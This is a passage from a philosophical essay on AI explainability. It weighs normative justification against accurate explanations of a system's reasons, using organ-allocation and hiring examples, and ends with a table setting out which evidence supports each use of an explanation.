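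The preference for shared reasons makes sense if the reasons show how an adviser decides. But the researchers had generated a reply for each combination of choice and value, so people were choosing between advisers partly on the basis of reasons that had not led to the recommendations.

### Asking for a justification instead

*Justifiability and AI* recommends that we stop asking for a system's motivating reasons and ask instead for normative reasons that justify its output. It compares this to an appeal in court, where the appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are good ones, without trying to discover what really moved the trial judge.

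Suppose an algorithm puts a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. On this view, Tom should hear why his place is fair, perhaps because other patients need a kidney more or are more likely to survive the operation. People, not another algorithm, should give this justification, because it requires moral judgement. They can do so without knowing how the algorithm works, just as doctors can justify prescribing paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

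This proposal avoids every question about what happens inside the system, and it suits decisions where people mainly care whether the result is fair. It also requires an account of whether the influential factors *should* matter, which a list of those factors doesn't provide. But it cannot fully replace an accurate explanation. Herbert may be able to give excellent reasons for preferring three other applicants when the system in fact marked April down for her race, and those reasons would make the discrimination harder to see.

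Looking at results across many people may reveal such a bias, and *Justifiability and AI* recommends doing so. In one of its examples, four times as many Black patients as White patients are refused under a rule to treat the sickest first. That disparity is a reason to re-examine how doctors identify the sickest. But Baum and colleagues warn that a system can treat some women unfairly even when its overall statistics look unproblematic. A pattern across groups also does not establish what happened to April.

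One of the paper's own examples also counts against doing without the system's reasons. It describes a procedure for allocating organs that is transparent and otherwise fair, but lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would stop trusting the procedure. The example shows that understanding a system does not always lead to trust, but also that people can't tell whether their trust makes sense until they know which factors affect the outcome. Similarly, the paper accepts that evidence of a bribe to the trial judge would be relevant to the appeal judge, however good the written opinion was.

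Philosophers also disagree about whether people have a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right would often be unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, defends requiring explanations. If different uses of explanations need different information, a single right to "an explanation" is unlikely to serve them all.

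| Use | What must be true of the system | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | The cited information, or some other cited cause, affected the output | Changing one entry at a time, and checking the system's information against the facts |
| Predicting the next output | Its outputs follow the stated pattern in similar cases | Tests on many similar inputs |
| Settling a disagreement of fact | It had the stated information and used it | Tests of that entry, together with the applicant's records |
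| Locating a disagreement of relation | The information had the stated direction and weight, and the stated effect on other considerations | Tests that change several facts in combination, and internal interventions where different processes would give the same outputs |
| Contesting a decision | The stated factors were the main ones in this particular case | Repeated runs of the applicant's own file with changes, and access for an independent auditor |
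| Holding the human decision-maker responsible | The stated roles and weights are accurate | The same tests, and a record of what the person knew when deciding |
| Trusting it in new situations | The information would keep its role when circumstances change | Tests on unfamiliar cases, and interventions that show the same internal process at work in them |
| Justifying the output | Good normative reasons support the result, whatever process produced it | Moral argument, and a comparison of results across groups |
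| Holding the system itself responsible | It controls its conclusions, and on Boghossian's view also takes its premises to support them | No agreed test |
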